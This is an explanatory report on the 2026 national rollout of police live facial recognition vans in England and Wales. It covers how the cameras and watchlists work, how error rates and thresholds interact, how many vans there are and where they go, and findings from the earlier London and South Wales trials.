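# The national rollout of police facial recognition vans in England and Wales, 2026

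## How a facial recognition van works

On 26 January 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced 40 more live facial recognition vans for police in England and Wales, adding to the ten the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had already funded. Cameras on these vans compare the face of everyone who walks past with a list of people the police are looking for. Ministers and senior officers value the vans as a fast way to find wanted people. Critics in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) object that scanning everybody undermines the presumption of innocence.

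Campaigners also object that Parliament has never passed a law to govern the technology (Big Brother Watch, *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*). Police have a legal basis for using it, as the Home Office explains in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), but that basis rests on common law powers and a patchwork of equality, human rights and data protection law.

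### Three technologies under one name

Police use facial recognition in three ways. Vans are used only for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of people passing by with a watchlist. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes a face from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam or a video doorbell after a crime and searches for it among custody images, the photographs police take of people on arrest. Forces run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone app to photograph someone they have already stopped and check the picture against custody images on the spot. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use the app, and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has begun a six-month trial with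 a small number of trained users.

In a retrospective search or a phone check, an officer has chosen one person's image for a reason, but a van's live facial recognition software processes every face that comes within range. Nearly all of those faces belong to people the police have no interest in, which is why most of the privacy argument is about live facial recognition.

The successes that ministers cite come from all three kinds of facial recognition. In the foreword to the consultation, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, attributes 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 to the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, and 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024 to retrospective searches. (The factsheet describes the 127 as suspects identified rather than arrests.) Vans played no part in the retrospective searches. The government's claim that facial recognition is the biggest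 breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching also covers all three kinds, so without separate figures it cannot be treated as a claim about vans.

### Who decides where a van goes

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, each led by a chief constable (in London, a commissioner). These chiefs are operationally independent, so ministers can supply money and equipment but do not direct a force's daily operations. The Home Office announced the first ten vans in August 2025, in *Live Facial Recognition technology to catch high-harm offenders*, and let each force decide how and when to use them. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The British Transport Police, which covers the railways, is a national force outside the 43.

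Police forces in England and Wales share guidance from the College of Policing, their professional body. The main document, *Live facial recognition*, tells each chief officer to write and publish a force policy, put one senior officer in charge of the technology, and complete data protection, equality and community impact assessments. Forces should test suppliers' claims about accuracy, set their own target for false alerts, and publish a register of deployments. The guidance covers only the open use of cameras to find people as they walk past. It does not cover covert use, following somebody from camera to camera across a city, or systems run by shops and other private companies.

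The national fleet of vans operates under local rules. The Home Office gives the example of a resident of Croydon, in south London, who would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, the national guidance, and the local force's policy and impact assessments to fully understand why the police may scan faces on the high street.

### Before the van arrives

Before a deployment, an officer applies for permission and sets out an intelligence case, meaning the reasons for expecting people on the watchlist to be in that place at that time. Under the College's guidance, those reasons must amount to reasonable grounds for suspicion about at least one person on the list, and the officer must record them clearly enough for an outsider to follow. A superintendent or more senior officer then decides whether to authorise the deployment. In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life, an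 inspector can authorise it, but a superintendent must review that decision as soon as practicable.

The authorising officer has to find the deployment necessary, not just useful, and proportionate to its effect on everyone who will walk past. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) has the officer ask whether door-to-door enquiries would be enough and, if not, whether fewer cameras or a shorter session would be.

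Force policies are looser than the Home Office's 2025 assurance that the vans would go out only on "specific intelligence". *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Metropolitan Police's rules, lists three permitted grounds for a deployment: specific intelligence that a particular person will be at a location, the protection of an event or critical infrastructure, and a crime hotspot, meaning a small area with high or fast-rising crime for its part of London. Under the hotspot ground, police can deploy a van because of an area's crime figures, without a tip about anyone's movements. The British Transport Police also allow an authorising officer to put people on a watchlist without specific intelligence about where they are. The courts have considered whether such rules are tight enough.

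Officers make a new watchlist for each deployment, drawn from a much larger stock of police images. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) allows them to load it no more than 24 hours before the start, so that it does not include people the police have already found. British Transport Police lists typically have between several hundred and a few thousand entries. Most of the pictures are custody images, which suit the software well because they are face-on and evenly lit, with a plain background. The authorising officer must approve any picture from outside the police.

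The people on the list are a more mixed group than the phrase "wanted criminals" implies. They can include

- people wanted by the courts, and people suspected of an offence;
- people on bail or under a court order who would break its terms by being there;
- missing people at increased risk of harm;
- people who pose a risk of harm to themselves or others;
- by exception, victims, witnesses and close associates of a wanted person.

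The College's example of a case for seeking witnesses is a gang knife attack where the only CCTV footage shows the faces of bystanders but not the attackers. If those bystanders could have vital information, a force may be able to justify looking for them. The threshold is high, and practice varies between forces. The British Transport Police, for example, left missing people off their lists when their pilot began in February 2026. Officers must also record whether a list includes anyone believed to be under 18, under 13 or disabled. Software recognises children up to 13 less reliably and confuses them with each other more often, so including them raises technical as well as ethical problems.

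Police forces should announce a deployment in advance on their websites and social media unless a critical threat makes that impractical, according to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition technology guidance published*. Avon and Somerset Police (2026), for instance, announced on 5 November 2026 plans for a first deployment in Bath on 25 November, with equipment and expertise on loan from South Wales Police. They promised marked vehicles and signs outside the area the cameras cover.

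People do not have to walk past the camera. British Transport Police commanders must brief their officers that they have no power to make anyone cooperate with it, and that there are reasonable routes around it. But people can only choose to avoid the camera if they notice the signs. The claimants in the High Court case objected that the cameras can scan people without their consent or knowledge. Signs make a deployment open, but not everyone who passes has chosen to be scanned. The tourists and office workers Reuters described on a busy London street in May 2026 were there for other reasons.

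### In front of the camera

The Home Office's plain-language *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025) explains that a passer-by sees signs, officers and a van with a camera on top. The College of Policing's *Terminology* uses the term "zone of recognition" for the space within the camera's view where a face appears large and sharp enough for the software to use. This zone is smaller than the full picture, so a person can be on camera without passing through it.

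Current facial recognition systems typically need 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of a person's eyes, according to the British Transport Police. A typical two-megapixel camera can therefore handle at most three or four people side by side. Officers look for a spot where the street narrows and people face the lens, but if it is too narrow, people bunch up and hide the faces behind them. Strong sunlight from one side also spoils the image.

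The software then works through the same steps for each face, many times a minute:

1. It detects a face in the video. Operators can set how many faces it analyses in each frame, and if they set the number too high the system lags or skips frames, and people slip by.
2. It measures the features of the face and turns them into a face template, a string of numbers.
3. It compares that template with the template of every image on the watchlist.
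4. Each comparison produces a similarity score. A higher score means that the two faces are more alike.
5. If a score reaches the threshold that the police have set, the system raises an alert.

A template works only with the algorithm that made it. A force that changes its software has to make new templates from the original pictures, and accuracy results for the old software do not apply to the new software. The ten vans of 2025 use the same algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were already using, which Computer Weekly identified as NeoFace V4 from the Japanese company NEC. Its scores range from 0 to 1.

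An alert shows officers the face from the street beside the face from the watchlist. In the video they watch, the faces of people who have not triggered an alert are blurred.

### From alert to conversation

Two people normally review an alert. The operator, who watches the system, gives a first opinion, and then an engagement officer on the street decides whether to approach. They have to consider what might have caused the software to make a mistake. Rain, glare, dim light, a head covering, a cigarette or a downward glance can all do so. They also have to be quick, because the person is walking away.

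If the officer does approach, the alert gives them no powers beyond those of ordinary policing. Under the British Transport Police policy, an alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, a search or a detention. The officer should make further checks first, but may act and check afterwards if they genuinely believe that waiting is impossible. Officers can ask questions, as they can of anybody. Refusing to give a name is not an offence in itself and does not automatically justify an arrest. Some people who are correctly matched are not due to be arrested. For example, a person under a court order may only need to show that they are keeping to its terms.

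The Home Office relies heavily on this human check when it responds to concerns about errors. The check is a real safeguard against a computer's mistake leading straight to an arrest, but it protects people less well from being stopped. British Transport Police officers are generally expected to speak to the person if their review supports the match, and they may well accept a match to an innocent lookalike, because the resemblance triggered the alert. The mistake then comes to light during the conversation, after the person has been stopped.

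### What the police keep

If a person triggers no alert, the software automatically deletes their face template at once. The Court of Appeal treated this as crucial in an earlier case about South Wales Police.

Official descriptions often slightly overstate how much data the police delete. The Home Office, for example, said in its consultation that where there is no match "the image is deleted immediately". That is true of the biometric template, but the cameras also record ordinary video. Both the Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police can keep this for up to 31 days, or longer in certain cases, such as when it is evidence or somebody has made a complaint. The video is not biometric data, and forces keep other CCTV for about as long.

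How long police keep the data of someone who triggers an alert depends on the force. The British Transport Police delete the biometric data within 24 hours of the deployment unless they need it for an investigation or a complaint. South Wales Police also kept match data for up to 24 hours, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). The Metropolitan Police give no time limit in a public leaflet, saying only that they keep the data where there is "a policing need for it". Under national guidance, forces should delete false alerts as soon as possible, and within 31 days at most.

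The Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police both delete the watchlist within 24 hours. Outside checks on these practices are fairly rare. According to Nation.Cymru, the data protection regulator audited the South Wales and Gwent forces and found a high level of assurance overall, but told South Wales Police to document its retention periods for live facial recognition accurately and consistently.

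### Two kinds of error

A van can fail by missing somebody who is on the watchlist or by flagging somebody who is not. Each failure has its own measure, and most confusion about accuracy comes from mixing up the two measures.

The true-positive identification rate is the share of passers-by on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies. If ten people on the list walk past and the system correctly identifies nine, the rate is 90%. The false-positive identification rate is the share of passers-by not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. If one in every 1,000 of these people triggers an alert, the rate is 0.1%. Police documents usually call these the true recognition rate and the false alert rate.

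The first rate cannot be worked out from an ordinary day's policing, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked by unnoticed. To measure it, forces put volunteers from their own staff on a test list, send them past the camera and count how many the system catches. The second rate is easier to measure, but the British Transport Police distinguish two versions of it, one before the operator has looked at the alerts and one after the operator has thrown out the obvious mistakes. The later figure will look better, and it measures the software and the operator together.

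The threshold links the two kinds of error. Suppose ten people on the watchlist and 10,000 others walk past a van in a day. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Faces on watchlist | Listed people found (of 10) | False alerts (from 10,000 others) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 90% | 0.2% | 69% |
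| 0.6 | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.02% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 10,000 | 8 | 20 | 80% | 0.2% | 71% |

In the first three rows, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes 18 false alerts, but one more wanted person goes undetected. Raising it to 0.7 removes the last two false alerts, but half of the people on the list now walk past undetected. No setting is correct in itself. A force has to make a policing judgment about how many strangers it is prepared to stop for each wanted person it finds. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) warns forces and suppliers against pursuing a high true-positive rate, because this may produce more false alerts than officers can handle. Its rule of thumb is a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less in most situations, which would allow up to ten false alerts in this crowd.

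The last column has a different denominator from the others. At a threshold of 0.6, the invented system wrongly flags 0.02% of the people who pass, and 20% of its alerts are wrong. Both figures are correct because people on a watchlist are so rare in a crowd that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces a noticeable share of the alerts. Supporters of the vans will tend to quote the first figure, and opponents the second.

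The bottom row shows the effect of a longer watchlist. The software compares each passer-by with every face on the list, so each extra face adds another chance of a false match. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is p, and the list has N faces, the chance that a given stranger triggers an alert is 1 − (1 − p)^N, assuming that the comparisons are independent. When Np is small, this is very nearly Np. In the example, p is one in five million, and the software, the threshold and the crowd stay the same. With 1,000 faces on the list, one stranger in 5,000 triggers a false alert, which makes two in the day. With 10,000 faces, about one in 500 does, which makes twenty.

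Test figures follow this pattern. For the NEC software at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported a false match for one person in 60,000 with 1,000 images on the watchlist, and for one in 6,000 with 10,000 images. By this arithmetic, doubling the watchlist has the same effect on the number of false alerts as doubling the crowd, although the College of Policing describes the size of the list as the lesser influence. The British Transport Police cite false alerts as a key reason to keep their lists as small as the operation allows. But larger lists are tempting, because each added face is another person the van might find.

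## How many vans there are and where they go

The Home Office has funded ten live facial recognition vans and promised 40 more. Several forces already had vans before the national programme began, and no official figure includes both groups. The most likely total is about 20 vans in mid-2026 and about 60 once the new ones arrive, but these estimates are inferred from inconsistent government statements.

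### The first ten

Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced the first ten vans on 13 August 2025. The Home Office sent them to seven forces: Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, Bedfordshire, and two pairs, Surrey with Sussex and Thames Valley with Hampshire. It did not say how many each would get. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, has separate notices for West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, Bedfordshire and Surrey, and a joint notice for Thames Valley and Hampshire. Each covers equipment for two mobile units, which accounts for all ten vans.

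Every contract went to the British arm of NEC at the same price, £89,271.96. The price covers software, hardware, support and maintenance until June 2030, with an option to extend for up to two years. This works out at about £45,000 a van over five years, or £9,000 a year. The notices do not mention buying the vehicles, so the price probably covers the facial recognition equipment but not the van.

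The forces bought the vans through a national framework, a list of approved suppliers that saves each force from running a full tender. BlueLight Commercial, a non-profit buying consortium for the emergency services, set it up in spring 2025 with NEC, Digital Barriers and Bedroq as the three suppliers. Biometric Update's *New UK facial recognition vans equipped with NEC software* put the framework's value at £20 million, far more than was needed for the ten vans.

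### Forty more

The Home Office promised 40 more vans in *From local to national* (2026), the white paper (a formal statement of government plans) that Shabana Mahmood published in January. Paragraph 296 commits £11.6 million to live facial recognition "capabilities" and their national coordination, and over £26 million to developing and delivering a national facial recognition system. The white paper lists that system separately from the vans, so the £26 million should not be counted as part of their cost.

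According to the same paragraph, the vans are meant to support police in "town centres and high crime hot spots" by finding wanted people, including those wanted for serious violent and sexual offences.

The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025, and it was still running when Mahmood announced the vans. Ruth Ehrlich of the campaign group Liberty said that rolling out such tools during a consultation "undermines public trust", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026). The white paper makes the new framework subject to the consultation responses, but not the purchase of the vans, so the consultation could still shape the rules for using them after the decision to buy them had been made. The Home Office holds that police already have a legal basis for using the technology, so in its view it had no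 legal reason to wait, but this does not address Ehrlich's concern about trust.

### Five times as many, or three?

In January, the Home Office's *White paper sets out reforms to policing* promised a "five-fold" increase, to 50 vans. On 10 June, the ministry's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced 40 more "units", "tripling current capacity". On 4 November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced an £11 million investment "to triple the number" of vans. Judging by the sums and the number 40, all three announcements appear to be about the same purchase.

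Adding 40 vans multiplies a fleet by five only if it starts with ten vans, and by three only if it starts with 20. If "triple" is a rounded figure, the starting number could be anywhere from 16 to 26.

The missing vans are probably ones that forces already had. Vans were already in use in London, south Wales and Essex when the Home Office announced its first ten (BBC News, *Government expands police use of facial recognition vans*). The Metropolitan Police had four (Liberty Investigates, *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, 2025). Essex Police had sought a supplier for two, in a tender reproduced in Defence Online's *Live Facial Recognition Delivery Partner*. South Wales Police's total is less clear, but the force must have had at least two, since it lent Bedfordshire "vans" in 2024 (NEC Software Solutions, *Bedfordshire Police deploy NeoFace Watch*).

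| Vans counted | Before | After 40 more | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by the Home Office | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| The same, plus four in London and two in Essex | 16 | 56 | 3.5 times |
| The same, plus at least two in south Wales | 18 | 58 | 3.2 times |
| Starting number implied by "triple" | 20 | 60 | 3 times |

The fit is good enough to make this the best explanation, but it is still an inference because the Home Office has not said which vans it counted in June or November. The London figure dates from 2025 and may have changed. Other forces have bought equipment too, including Northamptonshire, whose own contract with NEC is worth £240,000 before tax and runs from February 2026 for up to four years (Northamptonshire Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner's *Decision Record 600*). The published summary does not mention vans, so it is unclear whether the contract adds to the total.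 The word "units" in June's announcement could also include equipment that is not in a van, although the Home Office went back to "vans" in November.

If the inference is right, "five-fold" describes the growth in the Home Office's own purchases and overstates the growth in police capacity. England and Wales has had more than ten vans since August 2025. The number of vans also doesn't determine how often police use them. According to Liberty Investigates, forces deployed vans at least 256 times in 2024, up from 63 in 2023, when none of the Home Office's ten vans existed yet.

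### What "available to every force" means

In January the Home Office described the 50 vans as "available to every police force in England and Wales". The civil liberties organisation Statewatch pointed out in *England* (2026) that 50 would be enough for each of the 43 forces to have at least one, but the government has not promised to share them out that way.

The first ten vans, by contrast, each have a host force, and other forces can borrow them. In October 2025 an MP asked whether the government would assess the merits of extending Bedfordshire's capability to Hertfordshire and Cambridgeshire. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, replied that no assessment was needed because the vans were already available to both, "subject to operational need and local decision-making" (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025)). NEC Software Solutions describes the arrangement as "mutual aid", the long-standing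 system under which forces lend each other officers and equipment.

"Available" therefore means that a force may ask for a van. It must find a host with one to spare and get its own senior officer to authorise the deployment. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of UK forces, coordinated the distribution of the first ten vans with South Wales Police. No published rule covers what happens when two forces want the same van on the same day.

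Cambridgeshire took up the offer and borrowed Bedfordshire's vans for Peterborough town centre, according to Statewatch. It ran two six-hour operations there in May and June 2026 (McMillan (2026), in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*). These were the force's first use of the technology, and it later had to defend them publicly (Elworthy (2026), in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). By early October it had moved on to Cambridge city centre.

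Forces also lend vans beyond their neighbours. Suffolk used a van from Surrey, on the other side of London, for a day in Ipswich in August 2026 (*Facial recognition van leads to two arrests in Ipswich* (2026)). Bedfordshire now lends vans, but it started as a borrower in 2024, when South Wales Police sent vans and officers to the Bedford River Festival.

South Wales is not one of the seven host forces, but it still lends vans to other forces, including for a deployment that Avon and Somerset Police planned in Bath on 25 November 2026. Avon and Somerset described the loan as a way to learn from an experienced force while developing its own capability, and said the date was "subject to final operational authorisation". It is unclear whether the deployment went ahead, because neither the force nor the press appears to have reported a result or a cancellation by early December.

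Some forces use two vans at once. Hertfordshire had cameras on two police vans in Watford High Street in February 2026, according to the county's elected Police and Crime Commissioner, who oversees the force. Norfolk used two in Norwich a month later (Rimmer (2026), in *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich*). It is unclear from either account who owned the vans. The Home Office bought the first ten vans in twos, which would fit with forces normally using them in pairs. If they do, 50 vans could cover only about 25 places at a time.

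### High streets, shopping centres and crowds

Most of the newer forces have taken their vans to busy shopping areas. Northamptonshire Police used live facial recognition in Northampton, Kettering and Wellingborough over four days in November and December 2025 (Haines, 2025, *Live facial recognition operation in Northamptonshire leads to six arrests*). Thames Valley Police went to the Eden Centre, a shopping centre in High Wycombe, in June 2026.

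These places fit the white paper's reference to "town centres" better than they fit the government's leading argument for the vans, which is about catching violent and sexual offenders. After the High Wycombe deployment, the police passed on favourable comments from businesses, several of which had noticed less theft while officers were there (Thames Valley Alert's *Live Facial Recognition Deployment 12th June 2026* (2026)). Shop theft is a real problem, and the white paper stresses it too, but a van sent to deter shoplifters might not go to the same street as one sent to intercept rapists. A busy high street gives the cameras many faces to scan, and it may also have a lot of recorded crime simply because so many people go there.

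Police also use the technology at large gatherings. The Metropolitan Police used it at Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 and, in May, in a protest operation for the first time. For that operation, they planned to place the cameras in an area of Camden that people attending the far-right Unite the Kingdom march were likely to use. The white paper sets out the government's intentions, but it does not limit where a chief constable can send a van. In November the Home Office proposed a law to restrict use to places where officers believe wanted people could be present.

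### Which forces have used it

At least 16 of the 43 local forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by autumn 2026. POST had counted 13 in March. Statewatch's June list names 14 of the 16, and the other two are Hertfordshire and Northamptonshire. Neither POST's count nor Statewatch's list is a complete official register. Greater Manchester's start date comes from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition continues to keep communities safe* (2026), and those for Surrey and West Yorkshire come from Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition vans spread across seven additional UK cities*.

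The table gives the earliest dates that these sources support. Where "by" appears before a date, the force may have started sooner.

| Force | Earliest known use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 2016 | Liberty Investigates |
| South Wales | 2017 | Liberty Investigates |
| Bedfordshire | 2024, at the Bedford River Festival | NEC Software Solutions |
| Essex | By 2024 | Statewatch |
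| Suffolk | By February 2025, in Ipswich | *Facial recognition van leads to two arrests in Ipswich* |
| Hampshire | By 2025 (disputed) | Liberty Investigates |
| Northamptonshire | By 2025 | Liberty Investigates |
| Greater Manchester | October 2025 | Greater Manchester Police |
| Surrey | Autumn 2025 | Biometric Update |
| West Yorkshire | Autumn 2025, in Leeds | Biometric Update |
| Hertfordshire | By 27 February 2026, in Watford | Hertfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner |
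| Norfolk | 22 March 2026, in Norwich | Rimmer |
| Cambridgeshire | May 2026, in Peterborough | McMillan |
| Thames Valley | First half of 2026 | Statewatch |
| North Wales | By June 2026 | Statewatch |
| Sussex | By June 2026 | Statewatch |

Sources differ on when Hampshire first used the technology. Liberty Investigates listed Hampshire among eight forces that had used it by 2025, while Statewatch dated the force's first use to the six months before June 2026. Statewatch may not have counted an earlier trial with borrowed equipment, but neither source makes this clear. Avon and Somerset would be the seventeenth force if the Bath deployment took place. The count excludes the British Transport Police.

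The table also includes forces that used borrowed vans, such as Suffolk and Cambridgeshire, and a force can appear after a single afternoon's trial. Hertfordshire's commissioner, by contrast, said in March that live facial recognition was becoming "business as usual" there.

### What is still unpublished

Statewatch reported in June 2026 that nobody outside government knew which forces would get the 40 new vans, or when. By early December the Home Office still appeared not to have published an allocation or delivery dates, and it had not named a supplier. The existing framework runs until March 2029, according to Contracts Finder (2025), so the Home Office or the forces could use it again and choose any of the three companies on it.

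The choice of supplier affects more than the price, because any algorithm other than NEC's would need new accuracy tests. In November the Home Office said the algorithm in the vans it funds had already been independently tested. This may mean it expects to stay with NEC, but the statement was not a contract announcement.

The Home Office has published no breakdown of the £11.6 million budget, and it is not clear whether any of the money will pay for people to operate the vans. The budget comes to £290,000 for each of the 40 vans, more than six times the £45,000 that NEC charges to equip one of the first ten. The cost of the vehicles must account for some of the difference, and the budget also covers national coordination. Essex's tender for the software and hardware to put two working vans on the road had an estimated value of £400,000, or £200,000 each, so the Home Office's figure is plausible.

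Those people may well cost more than the equipment. One of the few public figures comes from Holyhead, a ferry port in north Wales, where Immigration Enforcement ran a six-day trial in November 2025. Its £50,000 budget covered technical support from the police and the preparation of watchlists (Parallel Parliament's *Holyhead Port* (2026)). That is about £8,300 a day, apparently excluding the cost of the officers who stop people. At that rate, the whole £11.6 million would cover only about 35 days of work for each of the 40 vans, with nothing left to buy them. This is only a rough indication of scale, because a short trial at a port is probably more expensive per day than routine use by a force with its own trained staff.

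Londoners have the same difficulty with the vans already on their streets. The Metropolitan Police maintains that live facial recognition lets it do more for public safety than it otherwise could. Zoë Garbett, a London Assembly member who wants the force to stop using the technology altogether, objected in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that nobody can prove this without knowing the true cost of deployments. Her objection should trouble supporters too, because an arrest made with a van has to be compared with what the same officers could have done with the same money.

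In April 2026, three months after the announcement of the 40 vans, Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had also made no final assessment of their cost-effectiveness against traditional methods (Parallel Parliament's *Surveillance* (2026)). She promised an impact assessment alongside the new legislation. In an earlier answer, also carried by Parallel Parliament, she said that the Home Office held no data on arrests from facial recognition because individual forces decide on deployments. Forces publish their own results, and the Home Office is paying for a national evaluation.

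### A small part of a large reform

The vans are a small part of what the government calls the biggest change to policing in two centuries. The Home Office said it was investing over £140 million in police technology, of which £11.6 million, roughly a twelfth, is for live facial recognition. Most of the rest is for artificial intelligence that does office work, such as redacting documents, transcribing calls and sorting digital evidence. PoliceAI, the national centre that opened in June 2026 to test and spread such tools, has £75 million over three years.

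The government's police reforms could change who controls the vans. It plans to create a National Police Service, which would buy equipment for all forces and set compulsory standards for technology. The new service would absorb the National Police Chiefs' Council, which helped to distribute the first ten vans, and the College of Policing, which writes the guidance on using them. The white paper still describes chief constables as operationally independent, so buying the vans nationally would not automatically give the service control over where they go.

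There may also be fewer chief constables to decide. The government wants to merge many of the 43 forces, though opponents include Hertfordshire's police and crime commissioner, who has called on the new prime minister to scrap the plan. Police and crime commissioners are due to be abolished in 2028. The Surrey and Bedfordshire contracts are in their commissioners' names and run until 2030, so other bodies will have to take over the contracts while the vans are still in use.

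## The earlier deployments in London and South Wales

The government's case for the vans rests largely on the record of two forces. The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition in August 2016 at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London. South Wales Police began in May 2017, in time for the Champions League football final in Cardiff. University researchers who observed both forces found that most of the alerts they could check were wrong. Both forces have since changed their software and settings, so the trial results do not measure the accuracy of today's vans.

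### Ten trials in London

The Metropolitan Police ran ten facial recognition trials between August 2016 and February 2019. These were also police operations in which officers looked for real suspects and could arrest them. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) reviews the trials. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, observed the last six from briefing to debriefing, mostly from the control room, and Daragh Murray, a lawyer at the same university, led the legal analysis.

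| Trial | Faces on watchlist | Alerts | Known to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2016 | 266 | 1 | 0 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2017 | 528 | 96 | 1 |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall, November 2017 | 42 | 7 | No figure |
| Port of Hull, June 2018 | 144 | 0 | None possible |
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 5 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 1 |
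| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | 3 |

The numbers of correct alerts at the two carnivals come from Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, and the rest of the table comes from Fussey and Murray.

The last six trials produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before officers were on the street and one repeat alert for the same person, which left 42. Officers dismissed 16 as implausible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. Four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that the system had matched 14 of them incorrectly and eight correctly.

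These counts produce very different success rates. Eight correct matches out of 42 alerts is 19%, but eight out of 22 completed stops is 36%. Researchers in Cardiff counted an alert as correct whenever the operator believed it, which would give 62% here (26 out of 42). Other evaluators divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives a tiny error rate. The campaign group Big Brother Watch divided by alerts when it said that 98% of police matches nationally were false. For a passer-by, the most relevant figure is probably the 14 wrong stops out of 22.

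The 19% is a minimum, since nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers dismissed. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for eight successes in 42 runs from about 10% to 33%.

Officers also judged the alerts poorly. Of the 26 they believed, only eight proved correct. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street before deciding whether the match was credible, and officers then tried to stop the person every time. At the second Romford trial, officers with handheld devices often overruled control-room decisions not to stop someone. These findings are directly relevant to the Home Office's reliance on human review, because a new algorithm does not by itself change how officers respond to an alert.

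Because the watchlist was out of date, the software flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser matters that would probably not have put them on the list. Avoiding the cameras could also arouse suspicion, and at one site it added 18 minutes to the walk.

The trials were better at testing the software than at showing whether it was useful to the police. Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for assessing its usefulness. The force ran a trial with a watchlist of volunteers only, but not until April 2019, after all ten public trials.

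### South Wales

South Wales Police applied to the Home Office for £1.95 million, and the Home Office made an independent evaluation a condition of the funding. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covers the period from May 2017 to March 2018. The Cardiff University team observed deployments, analysed the system's data and the operators' logbooks, and surveyed the operators.

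The first big deployment was a hard test, with more than 310,000 people in Cardiff on the day of the final and a watchlist of about 1,200 images that included photographs from foreign police forces and social media. Over the week the system raised 2,632 alerts, of which operators judged 78 (3%) to be correct. *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'* (Hudson, 2018) reported 8%.

Results improved at later events. The table leaves out alerts for police staff on a test list, except at the Champions League final.

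| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged correct by operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, 2017 | S17 | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, Porthcawl, September 2017 | S17 | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match, October 2017 | Mostly S17 | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
| Four rugby internationals, autumn 2017 | M20 | 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Three Six Nations rugby matches, early 2018 | M20 | 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) |

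S17 and M20 are successive algorithms from NEC. The evaluation attributes the rise from 3% to 46% to M20 and to operators' growing familiarity with the settings. Both probably helped, but the older S17 had the best rate in the table, at the Elvis festival, where the force used a higher threshold and better photographs and the crowd was much smaller. Eighteen alerts are too few to prove much, but they suggest that M20 does not fully explain the rise.

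The quality of watchlist photographs affected how many alerts the system produced. Fifteen people on the Champions League watchlist accounted for over a quarter of all alerts, and 13 of them had been photographed outside a custody suite, often squinting, smiling or with their heads at an angle. The force then used only good custody images and changed how its officers took them. Some faces still produced false alerts, including one woman whose picture had no obvious fault but led to ten across the rugby matches.

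The 46% figure overstates the system's accuracy, because an alert was counted as correct if an operator believed it. Of the 22 people whose alerts were counted as correct at the Six Nations matches, seven turned out to be the wrong person when officers stopped them. That leaves at most 15 correct alerts out of 48, or 31%. Officers arrested five people, and the logbooks give no clear outcome for the rest.

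Davies and colleagues also saw the software freeze in dense crowds and fail after dark, and one alert arrived 90 seconds late. The force initially set the software to allow up to 300 faces a second but had to cut this to 50, and NEC later recommended 20. All 14 extra cameras, which cost £4,800 each, steamed up because of a manufacturing fault.

Over the ten months, the van and fixed-camera deployments led to 18 arrests. The evaluation concluded that the technology could help police find people, but only with considerable investment and effort. It proposed the term "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition, since people made the decisions. Fussey, Davies and Innes, researchers from the two studies, later took up the idea together in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*. They argue that officers' discretion shapes what the technology can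 do, and that the technology in turn shapes their discretion.

### The interruption and the return

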